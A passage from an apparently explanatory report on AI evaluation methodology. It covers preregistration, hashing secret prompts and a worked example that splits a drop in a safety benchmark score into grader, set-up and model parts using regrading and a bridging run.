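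Under *PREP-Eval v1.0*, evaluators submit their protocol to a time-stamped repository before they begin. This preregistration stops them from choosing the margin or aggregation rule after seeing the results to get a more favorable one, but it doesn't measure the effect of any component. The Network calls preregistration best practice, yet none of the 635 benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' database had a link to a preregistration.

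Preregistration is awkward for capability tests because evaluators need to improve their prompts after they see how the model responds. The Network solves this by splitting the items. As a starting point, evaluators use 70% to 80% of them for tuning and calculate the published score from the 20% to 30% they have not touched. This is sound, but it makes the published score less precise. A test with 500 items would have only 100 to 150 left for the final score, and at a safe rate of 90% the standard error would rise from 1.3 pp to between 2.4 and 3.0 pp.

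### Cost, secrecy, gaming and lost models

Keeping a record takes much less work than running more tests. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two open-source agent tools save their settings after every run. Once such a patch is in place, each new record takes almost no extra work. The audit found omissions but no false statements, so automatic records might help more than stricter reviewers would. NIST also reports that many stakeholders, especially in industry, expect standard documentation to save them time.

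Extra runs are harder to afford. In the AILuminate example, using three prompt wordings and three judges costs nine times as much as using one of each. The Network does not say what evaluators with little money should do first. When a score changes, the best first step is usually regrading, followed by a bridging run.

The need for secrecy is a harder objection to answer. Companies may not want rivals to read a product's system prompt, and nobody should publish model output that contains working instructions for a weapon. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), accepts that disclosure norms will vary but says evaluators need to share enough for others to interpret the results accurately.

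As a compromise, an evaluator can publish a *hash* of the secret text, a short code computed from it. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi include a hash of the system prompt in their template for records. Readers can tell that the prompt stayed the same if the spring and autumn hashes match. Different hashes show that the prompt changed, but not whether somebody fixed a comma or added a safety rule. Only a further run can show whether the change affected the score.

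Evaluators can also keep test items private by giving a number for each item instead of its text. The Network recommends private items anyway, so that developers don't train models on them. Evaluators could send transcripts of hazardous tests to a government institute instead of publishing them. The institutes that traced the gap in Llama's maths scores did so by exchanging logs among themselves.

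Disclosure can also make gaming easier, since a developer that knows the exact prompts and grader can tune a model to them. But evaluators who are free to pick a single set-up can cheat too, by trying several and publishing the best result. Messing cites a re-analysis of text-labelling studies in which the choice of model and prompt could reverse the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects. Messing's pipelines, designed to average over such choices, cut the potential range of gaming by roughly 43%. Preregistration helps too, but only if the evaluator hasn't already tried the set-ups in private. Even an evaluator that discloses everything may have used a test that measures the wrong thing.

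Evaluators cannot do a bridging run on a model after the provider has withdrawn it, and no record can replace that run, so providers have to announce withdrawals early enough for evaluators to do one first. Evaluators should also record the date of each run, so that readers can use the provider's changelog, if there is one, to check which model an alias pointed to on that date.

### A minimum record for a score change

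For the company with the bank email, eight lines would be enough to make the fall from 92% to 85% interpretable:

| Line | Entry | What readers can't determine without it |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | assistant-2026-03-14, run on 2 April | Whether the bridging run used the same weights as the spring test |
| New model | assistant-2026-09-20, run on 6 October | Which weights scored 85% |
| Changed components | Template 3 to 4; single call to scaffold 1.2 with search and email; output limit 4,000 to 2,000 tokens; keyword rule to judge model of 1 August; framework 5.1 to 5.2 | Which changes could lie behind the set-up's part |
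| Published scores | 460 of 500 safe (92%), then 425 of 500 (85%) | How large the total change is |
| Regraded transcripts | Spring responses with the autumn judge: 445 of 500 (89%) | How much of the set-up's part came from the grader |
| Bridging run | Spring model in the complete autumn set-up: 435 of 500 (87%) | How much of the change came from the model |
| Interval | Model's part: −2 pp, 95% interval −4.7 to +0.7 pp (28 items became unsafe, 18 became safe) | Whether the model's part could be chance |
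| Margin | 3 pp, registered on 1 September | Whether the model's part is small enough to ignore |

The score fell by 7 percentage points, from 92% to 85%. The new judge accounts for 3 points (92% to 89%), the other four changes to the set-up account for 2 (89% to 87%), and the model accounts for 2 (87% to 85%). The 2 points attributed to the model apply only to the autumn set-up.

Without the bridging run, readers would have only the 89% and the 85%, and couldn't tell how much of the 4-point difference came from the model. If the company did the bridging run but skipped the regrading, readers would still know that the model accounted for 2 points, but nobody could divide the other 5 between the email tool and the stricter judge, and someone would probably blame the tool for a fall that came mostly from the judge.

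Leaving a component off the list causes a less obvious problem. Suppose the company omits the lower output limit. The part of the score change attributed to the model is still correct, because both models ran with that limit in the autumn set-up. But the limit may have turned some unsafe replies into empty ones, which the judge labels safe. If so, the tools and template lowered the safe rate by more than 2 points, and the limit offset part of that drop.

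A vague model name could make the most important line misleading. If the company had recorded only "assistant-latest", and that alias by then referred to the autumn release, the bridging run would have tested the autumn model a second time. The two scores would probably have been close, and the company would have concluded that its model hadn't changed.

With just the totals of 435 and 425, readers could calculate only an unpaired interval for the model's part of the change, from −6.3 to +2.3 pp. The item-level counts narrow it to between −4.7 and +0.7 pp. Both intervals include zero, so chance could explain the model's part.

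The company can't claim that the new model is as safe as the old one either. The 90% interval for an equivalence test runs from −4.2 to +0.2 percentage points, which is outside the 3-point margin at the lower end. The same data would have passed with a 5-point margin. The registration date on the last line shows that the company chose its margin before seeing the result.

To produce the whole record, the company ran the test one extra time and regraded 500 saved responses. The record contains no harmful requests, no model outputs and no part of the system prompt, so the company could publish it without revealing its test or its product.
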